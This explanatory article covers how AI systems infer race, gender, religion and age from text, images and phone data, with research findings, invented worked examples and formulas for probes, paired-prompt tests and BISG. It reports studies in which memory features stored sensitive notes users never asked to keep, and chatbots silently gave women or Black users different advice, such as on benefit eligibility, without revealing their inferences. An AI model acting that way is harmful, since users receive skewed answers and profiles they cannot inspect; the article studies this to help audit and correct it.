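# Demographic and Identity Inference by AI Systems: The Risks of Collecting Race and Other Social-Category Data, and How to Design Without It

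## What it means to infer a person's social category

Demographic inference means working out a person's race, religion, gender, age or similar characteristic from other information about them. Long before machine learning, advertisers and police officers inferred these characteristics from surnames, addresses or appearance. Software now infers them from photographs, recorded speech, browsing history and ordinary conversation, sometimes without anyone instructing it to.

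People disagree about whether the builders of such systems should collect this information at all. A hostile employer or government could use a record of someone's religion or ethnicity against them. But an organisation without such records will struggle to notice that its system fails one group more often than another. Much of the disagreement is about how the information got into the system and how people use it.

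### Terms

A social category is a group that people commonly use to classify one another, such as Buddhists. These categories are usually based on race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or age group.

A group label is a record, score or stored note that places a particular person in a social category. Some of the short notes that ChatGPT's memory feature keeps about users between conversations are group labels. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from chat histories donated by 80 users. It classified 7% of the notes as the kinds of data that European law protects most strictly, mostly details about health, and 54% of the users had at least one such note. The 7% is rough, because another model did the sorting and agreed with human annotators about three times in four. According to OpenAI's documentation, the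 system leaves out sensitive details unless the user asks it to remember them, but the researchers found an explicit request behind only 4% of all the notes.

A stated label is one that a person gives about themselves, such as by ticking "Hispanic or Latino" on a census form. An inferred label is one that a system or another person guesses from other information. Facebook, for example, inferred users' "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers target them by it, which led to a public backlash, according to the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Some labels don't fit neatly into either group. Dash and colleagues traced 84% of the ChatGPT notes directly to what the user had written, so a note that somebody is diabetic may simply repeat that person's words. Such a label is stated, but the user may have mentioned the diabetes to get advice about lunch, without intending it to be recorded.

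A model makes a hidden inference when it internally uses a guess about a person's social category without recording it as a label. Chatbot researchers call the resulting behaviour implicit personalization, which *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) defines as deducing a user's background from nuances in the prompt and changing the answer to match. The experiment in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used generated five-turn dialogues matched by topic. Each user turn contained one cue, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, without naming the group. A neutral version of each dialogue replaced the cues with bland fillers. If the model's answers differ consistently between the versions, the cues are the likely reason, even though the system's database contains no record of race or gender.

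A hidden inference can also become a label by accident. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what language models guess about people from their questions alone, points out that once a model includes such a guess in its output, other software may log it. The user then has a profile they cannot inspect or correct.

A proxy is ordinary information that correlates with a social category, such as a postcode or surname. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives a higher-stakes example, in which an agency with no record of people's immigration status can use their country of birth and spoken language to help infer it. Deleting a category label therefore does little to prevent inference while its proxies stay in the data.

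### How the information gets in

A person can state their own social category, someone else can assign it, or a model can guess it. Andrus and Villeneuve compare these methods on privacy, accuracy and cost, and none is best on all three.

Companies that ask people for their social category usually offer a list of options. Asking probably yields the most accurate labels, and the person at least knows that the record exists. But many people will not share sensitive details without a good reason, so the data has gaps. Companies often avoid asking because the question can make users wonder why it is being asked.

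A police officer, a clerk or a paid annotator with a photograph and a list of categories may assign a person's social category. The resulting dataset has fewer missing entries but more errors than self-reported data. Paying people to label a large dataset soon becomes too expensive, and annotators cannot determine some categories, such as sexual orientation, from a photograph of a face.

A model that infers a person's social category applies correlations learned from people whose category was already recorded. This takes little effort and is common in practice, though Andrus and Villeneuve rate it the most error-prone method when used alone. Almost anything can serve as input, including a face, an address or a pattern of purchases. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gave language models first names, dialect and earlier chat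 history as hints of a user's race or gender, alongside plain descriptions, and reports that tests using different cues may disagree. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a model can guess country, gender and age from text with the personal details removed, though the model it studied relied heavily on stereotypes. Voice is another possible input, but the speech models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) made limited use of how a speaker sounded when they chose answers to suit an age or a gender.

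An annotator's judgement and a model's guess both produce inferred labels, as defined above. The difference between inferred and stated labels has become a political matter in the United States. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed that the ten-yearly census stop asking about race, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The census has included the topic since the first count in 1790, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Federal statistics on race would continue without the question. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reported that the bureau could draw on government records and other surveys, but had not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts that way. The bureau could therefore end up assigning people a race instead of asking them for it, and civil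 rights advocates objected that the change would give officials more power, and respondents less, to determine a person's race.

### What it is for

An organisation may use information about users' social categories to adapt a service to them, make decisions about them, or audit the system. The arguments for and against using this information depend on the purpose, even when the label is the same.

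Advice is better when it is adapted to a person's circumstances. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that tailored advertising may well be more helpful, but they cite a survey in which most Facebook users disliked having sensitive characteristics determine what they saw. Partnership on AI is also concerned about a slower effect, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. People who learn what places them in a category begin to interpret their own behaviour through it, and then to act accordingly. The organisation considers this important for recommendation feeds that adapt to each user, but much less pressing when labels are used only to check for unequal outcomes.

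The argument for using social categories in decisions about people is that it makes those decisions more accurate. Insurers made this argument under the name "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. If a group's claims are higher on average, its members pay more, including those who will never make a claim. This use of social categories is the most directly open to the charge of discrimination, and the law tends to be strictest about it.

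Keeping group labels out of a decision does not make the decision equal. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software did not require anyone's race and used future cost as a stand-in for future need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs, partly because they had different access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

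Auditing a system for disparities does require social-category data, because an audit compares errors or outcomes between groups and needs some way of telling the groups apart. Andrus and Villeneuve give an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, when the federal health agency asked for racial data on everyone treated for symptoms and many state and local bodies left it out. The particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities was largely hidden until the data improved. An auditor is interested only in totals, but most methods still tie the label to the individual at some stage, and from then on the record is open to the same abuses as any other.

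### Why race and gender are harder to measure than height

Jacobs and Wallach begin with the simpler case of height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, or *reading = h + ε*. If the ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings approaches *h*. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles won't remove the error. Socioeconomic status is harder because it can't be measured directly. Researchers have to infer it from income, education, occupation and similar variables, with assumptions at every step.

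Race and gender are more like socioeconomic status than height. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race has several dimensions and that history and institutions made its categories. There may therefore be no single true value *h* for repeated measurements to approach. Race is still real, and they insist that it has material effects.

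Social categories change over time and differ between countries. The Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, the standard for American federal data, has seven minimum categories and describes them as "socio-political constructs". The office's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White", so an Egyptian American who was White under the 1997 standard is no longer White under the new one. The Census Bureau's main annual survey will still use the 1997 categories in 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). The American form has no counterpart to *parda*, the Brazilian census category for people of mixed or brown appearance.

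Changes in how race data is collected and processed can look like changes in the population. The share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and Contreras notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. A model trained on the older answers and tested on the newer ones could seem to have become less accurate even if neither the model nor the people had changed.

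Partnership on AI, drawing on work by the sociologist Wendy Roth, distinguishes the race a person identifies with from the race they select on a form, the race others take them to be, and the race they believe others take them to be. Ancestry is a separate concept, and genomics researchers warn against treating it as race. All of these can differ for the same person. Hanna and colleagues cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver's observation that a person's recorded race can change between records even within a single jurisdiction. They also examined the field's best-known dispute, over whether a risk score for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, treated Black defendants unfairly. One of the journalists behind the original analysis told them that he did not know how the county had determined anyone's race.

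Gender raises similar problems. Software that classifies gender from a face relies on appearance, which does not determine a person's gender, so it misclassifies many transgender and non-binary people. A person's identity may also change, so a label that was correct when recorded can become wrong.

Whether to use perceived or self-identified race depends on the question. When Airbnb's researchers set out to measure whether guests of different races were equally likely to be accepted, they used race as other people perceived it, because discrimination was most likely to be based on perception. If they had wanted to know how well the service suited people who consider themselves Black, perceived race would have been a poor substitute for asking people how they identify.

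### An invented job-advice assistant

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives advice on finding work. Of its 10,000 users, 1,000 belong to a social category we'll call group X. The chatbot gives a useless answer to 40% of group X and to 20% of everyone else.

| | Users | Useless answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| All users | 10,000 | 2,200 | 22% |

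The makers do not know who is in group X, so even a perfect count of useless answers gives them only the bottom row. An overall failure rate of 22% is compatible with any rate inside group X, from zero to 100%, because the 2,200 failures could include none of its members or all of them. Reading through the failures would not make the pattern obvious either, since more than four in five come from outside the group.

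The makers also can't tell why the gap exists. The assistant might be making a hidden inference from the way members of group X write, and so giving them less detailed advice. It might just as easily know little about the trades many of them work in. If it served group X as well as it serves everyone else, 200 fewer people would get a useless answer. To find those 200 by labelling every user, the company would have to create 10,000 group labels, 9,000 of them about people outside the group.

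## Finding out what a system already infers

Group X received worse advice from the job-advice assistant, and its makers could not tell whether this was because the model was inferring who belonged to the group. Nobody had told it to do so, but a model will learn to tell groups of people apart if that helps it predict what its developers trained it to predict.

### Why deleting the race field does not remove race

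A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. People of different ages and backgrounds write differently, so any clue about who wrote a passage makes its next word easier to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, so the model learns to keep track of the likely writer even if no one has labelled the writers. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commuter who complained online about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where this traffic manoeuvre is common.

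Systems that predict clicks or follows learn in much the same way. The social media platform X recommends accounts by representing each user as a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, reverse-engineered this recommender and found a direction in the numbers that matched users' left-right political positions. Other directions correlated with age and gender. As far as the researchers know, X's engineers never set out to profile anyone's politics. The system learned these patterns from whom people follow and what they respond to.

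Similar behaviour can arise without any such profile. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, found that the site tended to recommend political channels with the same leaning as the political videos a user had already watched. A system that only matched videos with similar videos could produce the same pattern.

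An example with invented numbers shows why deleting a field achieves so little. As before, 1,000 of the assistant's 10,000 users belong to group X. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in the messages of 30% of group X and 10% of everyone else, and two other cues appear at the same rates and are independent of the first within each group.

| Cues present | Group X | Everyone else | Share in group X |
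|---|---|---|---|
| None checked | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Two | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Three | 27 | 9 | 75% |

Each cue is weak, and most members of group X do not use it. But a user with all three is more likely than not to belong to the group, and a long conversation contains far more than three cues. Removing the cues along with the race field is rarely practical, because the model needs many of them to do its job. For example, a person's trade may hint at their ethnicity, but an assistant giving job-search advice can hardly ignore it.

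### What models recover from chats, scans and phones

Staab and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test of how well language models infer personal details from text. They collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including sex, age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time overall, about 98% of the time for sex and 63% for income. These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and scored only the attributes that a human reader had worked out with reasonable confidence.

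They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that replaced place names, ages and other details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where the user had more or less stated the answer. Accuracy dropped by 41 percentage points on the examples that human readers found easiest, but by only 8 on the hardest.

*AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which radiologists cannot do. The models could still do this after the researchers badly degraded the images, and the researchers could not establish what information the models were using.

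Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, and researchers have moved from public posts to private records. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, filtered out messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed users' demographics from the remaining messages. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model wrongly places people in a group or misses people who belong to it.

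| | Model's score | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model got someone's gender or country right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of their history. The country score needs some caution because most Brazilians can be identified by their Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names too. The errors followed a pattern. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. In its written explanations, it often treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American.

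For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 people in the United States to run it on their own phones. The app collected contacts, calendar entries, the current location and ten photos, selected partly by looking for screenshots, favourites and folders with names such as "private". Two open Llama models drew conclusions from this material in about three minutes. The app then showed each participant five of these conclusions, chosen for being sensitive, specific and likely to be right.

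Participants rated 48.8% of these conclusions completely accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About 9% of the conclusions concerned demographics, 4.5% religion and 1.4% sexual orientation. In one case, the model inferred that a user was probably a Latter-day Saint because organisation names in their contact list contained a particular term. The accuracy figure covers everything from home ownership to a bet on a basketball game, so it does not measure how well the app infers religion in particular. Radway and colleagues regard the accuracy figure as a lower bound, since an advertising company would have more data and far more computing power. Nearly a quarter of the conclusions were about the user "or someone close to them", so the app can also infer things about people who never installed it.

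Single conversations are much less revealing. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people who had described themselves in a survey. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess seven characteristics of the user from one conversation at a time. The model did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity it did worse, scoring 0.68 against 0.73.

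They also cite an earlier finding from *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that Llama 3.1 8B mostly guessed "White" unless the user stated their race. Llama identified 99.4% of Black users as Black when the prompt stated their race, but only 14.5% when the prompt was in African American Vernacular English and under 2% when the only cue was an earlier conversation. GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown" if the prompt contained no cue.

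These results conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on very different amounts of text. A PRISM conversation averages 3.4 turns, whereas the donated ChatGPT histories totaled 1.24 million messages before filtering. A chatbot may be able to infer little about a stranger from their first question, but the PRISM result doesn't show that the same is true of an assistant that keeps months of history.

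### Whether people get different answers

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a user's earlier conversation changes the answer to an unrelated question. They placed each PRISM conversation before a question whose answer should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor. Other questions covered legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. They then used a statistical model to compare the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups, controlling for the type of conversation and, in most comparisons, for the users' other characteristics.

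In some of these areas, Black and white users, or women and men, got significantly different answers to more than half of the questions. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility.

A statistically significant difference can still be small, and the largest average salary gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, which makes the answers easier to change. They did not check how many users had stated their identity in the conversation.

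Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment in 2026 with three other open models and a second set of conversations. Where salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360, but the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the recommended salary much better than the user's group did. Talk of luxury travel raised it, while talk of job hunting lowered it.

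Groups differ in the topics they discuss. Younger people discussed job hunting more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower figures. Topic is therefore a proxy for age here and can create a gap between age groups even if the model never infers anyone's age. But when the researchers took topic into account, the influence of users' social categories typically fell by only about 14%.

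Stereotyped details have a stronger effect. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, generated 14,000 artificial conversations from templates and filled some of them with foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with a group. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a story about attending a festival from their own culture. The model wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned their background. In other conversations, users stated their gender at the outset and then mentioned hobbies associated with another gender. Llama's internal activations still pointed to the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations.

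### Listing stored fields and memory notes

An inspection should start with what the system records, because this takes the least technical skill. It should cover database fields, memory notes, advertising segments and logs of the model's output. Searching for fields called "race" or "religion" will not find everything. In June 2025 the organisation AI Forensics revealed that advertisers on X could exclude people based on sensitive interests. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, the energy company TotalEnergies excluded users interested in "kosher" products, and Dell excluded those who engaged with content labelled "#lesbian". Both would look like ordinary interests in a list of advertising segments.

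A group label can also be a number with no obvious meaning. To find notes that people with opposing views consider helpful, X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, calculates a position for each contributor from how they rate other people's notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared these positions with political survey scales in 13 countries and found that they correlated. Political leaning is not a social category in the sense used here, but a score that tracks religion or ethnicity could arise in the same way. The inspector should check what each unexplained score correlates with.

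AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may keep records in less obvious places. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers recovered private information from an agent's memory just by sending it queries. Skills that an agent learns from one task and saves for later can also retain sensitive details.

This inventory cannot reveal a hidden inference, and asking the chatbot does not help much. In the template conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues used in 2025, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their replies to direct questions such as "What is my race?", even though their internal activations had often already shifted strongly towards that group.

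### Running paired prompts

A paired-prompt test looks for the effects of a hidden inference from outside the model. The tester takes a question that should have the same answer for everyone, makes two copies that differ only in a cue to the user's identity, and compares the replies. With the job-advice assistant, the cue might be a first name and the reply a recommended salary. If *yᵢ(A)* and *yᵢ(B)* are the salaries for question *i* under the two names, the effect of the cue on that question is

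*dᵢ = yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B)*

and the average of *dᵢ* over many questions estimates the overall effect. Two names from the same group will also produce slightly different salaries, so the tester needs to run some of those pairs for comparison. If the gap within a group is as large as the gap between groups, the test has found sensitivity to names and nothing more.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of supplying the cue. It chose names using North Carolina's voter registration data, keeping a name only if 90% of the people who had it belonged to the relevant group. A name can still suggest the wrong identity, and other cues can give quite different results.

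*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how much test results depend on the cue used to signal a user's identity. It used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue showed higher outcomes for Black users and another showed lower ones. Roughly a third of the time, a tester who used only one cue would have found a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues showed. The paper recommends using several cues that resemble real usage and reporting the result for each, because an average would hide the disagreement.

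Even a consistent difference does not prove that the model made a hidden inference. One of the three models, OLMo 2 7B, never identified a user as Black from African American Vernacular English when asked, yet its answers showed the largest dialect gaps. Rewriting a question in dialect changes its grammar and reading level, and the model may have responded to those changes directly. The cause matters to the developer because suppressing a guess about race will not help if the model is reacting to grammar.

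Paired prompts also miss any cue the tester did not think to try. Most of the published tests described here restrict the model to a yes, a no or a number, which makes the replies easy to compare but misses many other differences between them. For example, a chatbot could tell two people to see a doctor but explain the reasons far more carefully to one of them.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a category from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. It learns which combinations of these numbers go with which category. An inspector needs access to the activations, so outsiders cannot use this method on a closed commercial model.

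Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They first had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. At the end of each one they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last word. The probe estimated the probability of a category as

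*p = σ(x · θ)*

where *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of weights learned from the labelled conversations, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. On imaginary conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed these readings next to the chat, and tried it with 19 people. After six turns, the readings matched participants' self-reported age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them, though one said that if the guesses were always there, she would rather see and adjust them.

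Training data partly explains why accuracy drops with real people. As Neplenbroek and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a language model that invents a female user tends to convey her gender through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations may learn to detect the stereotypes. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real conversations in 2026, the probes usually beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their accuracy was low.

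A probe shows that a category can be read from a model's activations, but its most important limitation is that it doesn't show that the model uses the category. Activations preserve a great deal of information about the input, and some of it may have no effect on the output. A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can find a pattern that doesn't affect the model's answers.

Researchers studying X-rays faced this problem after the 2022 discovery. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Encoding of Protected Characteristics in Chest X-ray Disease Detection Models*, concluded that being able to read race from a model's internal features does not establish that its diagnoses depend on race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, did find models that used demographic information as a shortcut to a diagnosis,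 and found that models which encoded less of it were often fairer on data from new settings. Being able to read a category from a model's features is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a simple classifier may miss a category that the model encodes in a more complicated form.

### Changing the internal guess

To find out whether a category affects the output, an inspector can alter the activations and ask the same question again. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a direction learned by a probe:

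*x̂ = x + Nv*

Here *v* is the direction associated with, for example, low socioeconomic status, and *N* is the strength of the push. The researchers trained separate probes for this purpose and applied the push in ten of the model's layers. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings 93% to 100% of the time.

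Some of the changes were undesirable. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot initially suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available. Participants could use the dashboard to make similar changes, and three noticed that they got longer, more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

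This is much better evidence of use than a probe, but it shows what the model does with an altered guess, and the guesses that form in ordinary conversation may be weaker. A strong enough push will affect almost any model. When Neplenbroek and colleagues increased *N* in their 2025 experiments, the replies referred to the user's group more and more until they consisted of nothing else. An inspector should therefore keep the push within the range of differences that occur between real conversations.

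Removing a direction avoids part of this difficulty, because it adds nothing to the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed the left-right direction from X's contact recommender and found that its recommendations became more politically diverse without becoming less relevant. That suggests the recommender had been using political leaning unnecessarily. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer chatbots towards having no information about the user, the replies generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

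Finding the direction requires examples of people whose category is known. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used estimates of many users' political positions, and they doubt that a platform could produce such estimates without breaching European data protection law. They suggest using public figures, whose politics are publicly known, to train systems. The makers of the job-advice assistant have no obvious equivalent for group X. They could use invented conversations or recruit volunteers instead of labelling their 10,000 users, but they would then have to check that the probe also works on those users.

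## Measuring how often inferences are wrong and for whom

Measuring how often an inference is wrong requires comparing it with what people say about themselves, but organisations usually infer a social category when they don't have that information. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few datasets that contain both self-reports and the data used to make inferences, such as North Carolina's public voter register, which lists people's names and self-reported race.

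### How BISG guesses race

The best-known way to guess race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses surname and neighbourhood. Researchers developed it to study racial disparities in health care, and financial regulators later used it to check for discrimination by lenders that generally could not ask borrowers their race. Meta uses it to estimate the racial make-up of an advertisement's audience, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024). A Los Angeles case study, *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), applied a newer version of BISG to voters in California, which does not record their race.

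*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) describes the calculation, which needs two sets of census figures. The first gives the racial breakdown of people with each surname. The second gives the number of people of each race in each neighbourhood, which yields the share of the whole racial group that lives there. BISG multiplies the two:

*P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)*

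The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last step is to divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Here is an invented example with two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group living in this area | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Probability | 27% | 73% |

The surname alone makes A more likely, but members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in this area, so B is more likely overall. If the two area figures were swapped, the probability of A for the same surname would be 86%.

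The surname figures already reflect each group's national size, so multiplying them by the racial make-up of the neighbourhood would count that size twice.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. In practice, relatives often share a surname and live near one another, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The census surname files also omit many minority surnames because too few people have them, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) checked the method against voter files and found it consistently less accurate for small groups.

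### Why a small group gets so many wrong labels

Suppose the makers of the job-advice assistant buy a classifier to find members of group X. It flags 90% of the group and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged as group X | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| All users | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The classifier is correct for 94.5% of users, but a third of the people it flags do not belong to group X. Everyone else outnumbers the group nine to one, so even a low error rate among them produces many wrong flags. If group X made up half of the users, the same classifier would flag 4,500 people correctly and 250 wrongly. A vendor who tests a classifier on equal numbers from each group will therefore overstate how reliable its flags are when the group is a small minority.

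Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful the classifier is. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 90% of these users. A developer needs to know both how many members of each group the classifier misses and how many of its labels for that group are wrong.

### Who gets the wrong race

BISG's overall accuracy is often in the low to mid 80s per cent, according to *STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer model of the same kind. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, giving each voter the most probable label. It was right 81% of the time. Their counts give the following rates:

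| Self-reported race | Correct label | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 41% |

The method labelled about a third of Black voters White, but only 7% of White voters Black. Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is higher than the 65% in the table because they measure the share of people labelled Black who had described themselves as Black. That share leaves out the Black voters whom the method missed.

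Names alone can be even less informative. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and ran their names through four tools that guess race and four that guess gender. The best race tool mislabelled 14% of the scholars, even though the researchers counted partly correct guesses as correct. It mislabelled fewer than 10% of White and Asian scholars, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Middle Eastern and North African, and Filipino scholars.

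More training data would not solve this problem. Because of the history of slavery, Black and White Americans share many names, so a name often contains too little information to tell them apart. BISG uses the address to make up for this, which creates a different pattern of errors. Argyle and Barber's *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records* found that BISG was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as White if they lived in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. An analyst who used these labels to study income would find few wealthy members of minorities, partly because the method had labelled many of them White.

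When race labels are wrong, the smallest groups may almost disappear from the data. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of American datasets whose race labels came from various sources, including inference. These labels were wrong for more than 80% of the people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

### Who gets the wrong gender

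Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool that Lockhart and colleagues tested, misclassified 4.6% of the authors overall. It was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men, and it was wrong about every non-binary person because it offers only two answers. Its error rate for transgender people was 57%, although 92% of the transgender people it misclassified were also non-binary. Its error rate for transgender men was 8%.

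The tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men. Much of the reason is that English-language databases record Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, which drops the characters a Chinese reader would use to infer gender. For example, the masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang, Wei".

*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) found a smaller difference among surveyed bus passengers in Washington, D.C. It compared the gender guessed from passengers' first names with the gender they reported. The guesses were 94% accurate overall, but accuracy averaged 87% for Black and Asian names.

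Discarding the guesses a tool is least confident about can make the remaining data more accurate, but the data then covers fewer of the people it is supposed to describe. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, which compared three tools on names from around the world, found that this reduced mistakes among the remaining names but left so many people unclassified that the overall error rate rose. A disproportionate number of the unclassified people came from Asian countries.

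The criticism of gender classifiers began with software that analyses faces. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that it almost always treated gender as binary. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial services on photographs of people who had stated their gender. The services performed worse on transgender people and could not recognise non-binary people. These results are too old to establish the error rates of current face classifiers. But later work on names found the same problem with non-binary people, and a classifier whose only labels are male and female will mislabel them however accurate it is for everyone else.

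### When errors hide a gap and when they exaggerate it

Wrong labels also distort the results of a fairness audit. In the invented example, the assistant gives useless answers to 40% of group X and 20% of everyone else. Suppose the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the answers. Of the 1,350 users flagged as X, 900 belong to the group and 360 of them get useless answers. The other 450 were flagged wrongly, and 90 of them get useless answers. The failure rate among flagged users is therefore 33%, compared with just over 20% among unflagged users. The audit would measure a gap of about 13 percentage points, when the true gap is 20.

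In general, if the errors are unrelated to the outcome,

*measured gap = true gap × (p − q)*

where *p* is the share of flagged users who really belong to the group and *q* is the share of unflagged users who do. Here *p* is 66.7% and *q* is 1.2%, so the audit finds about 65% of the true gap. Each group in the audit contains some people from the other, which pulls the two averages together.

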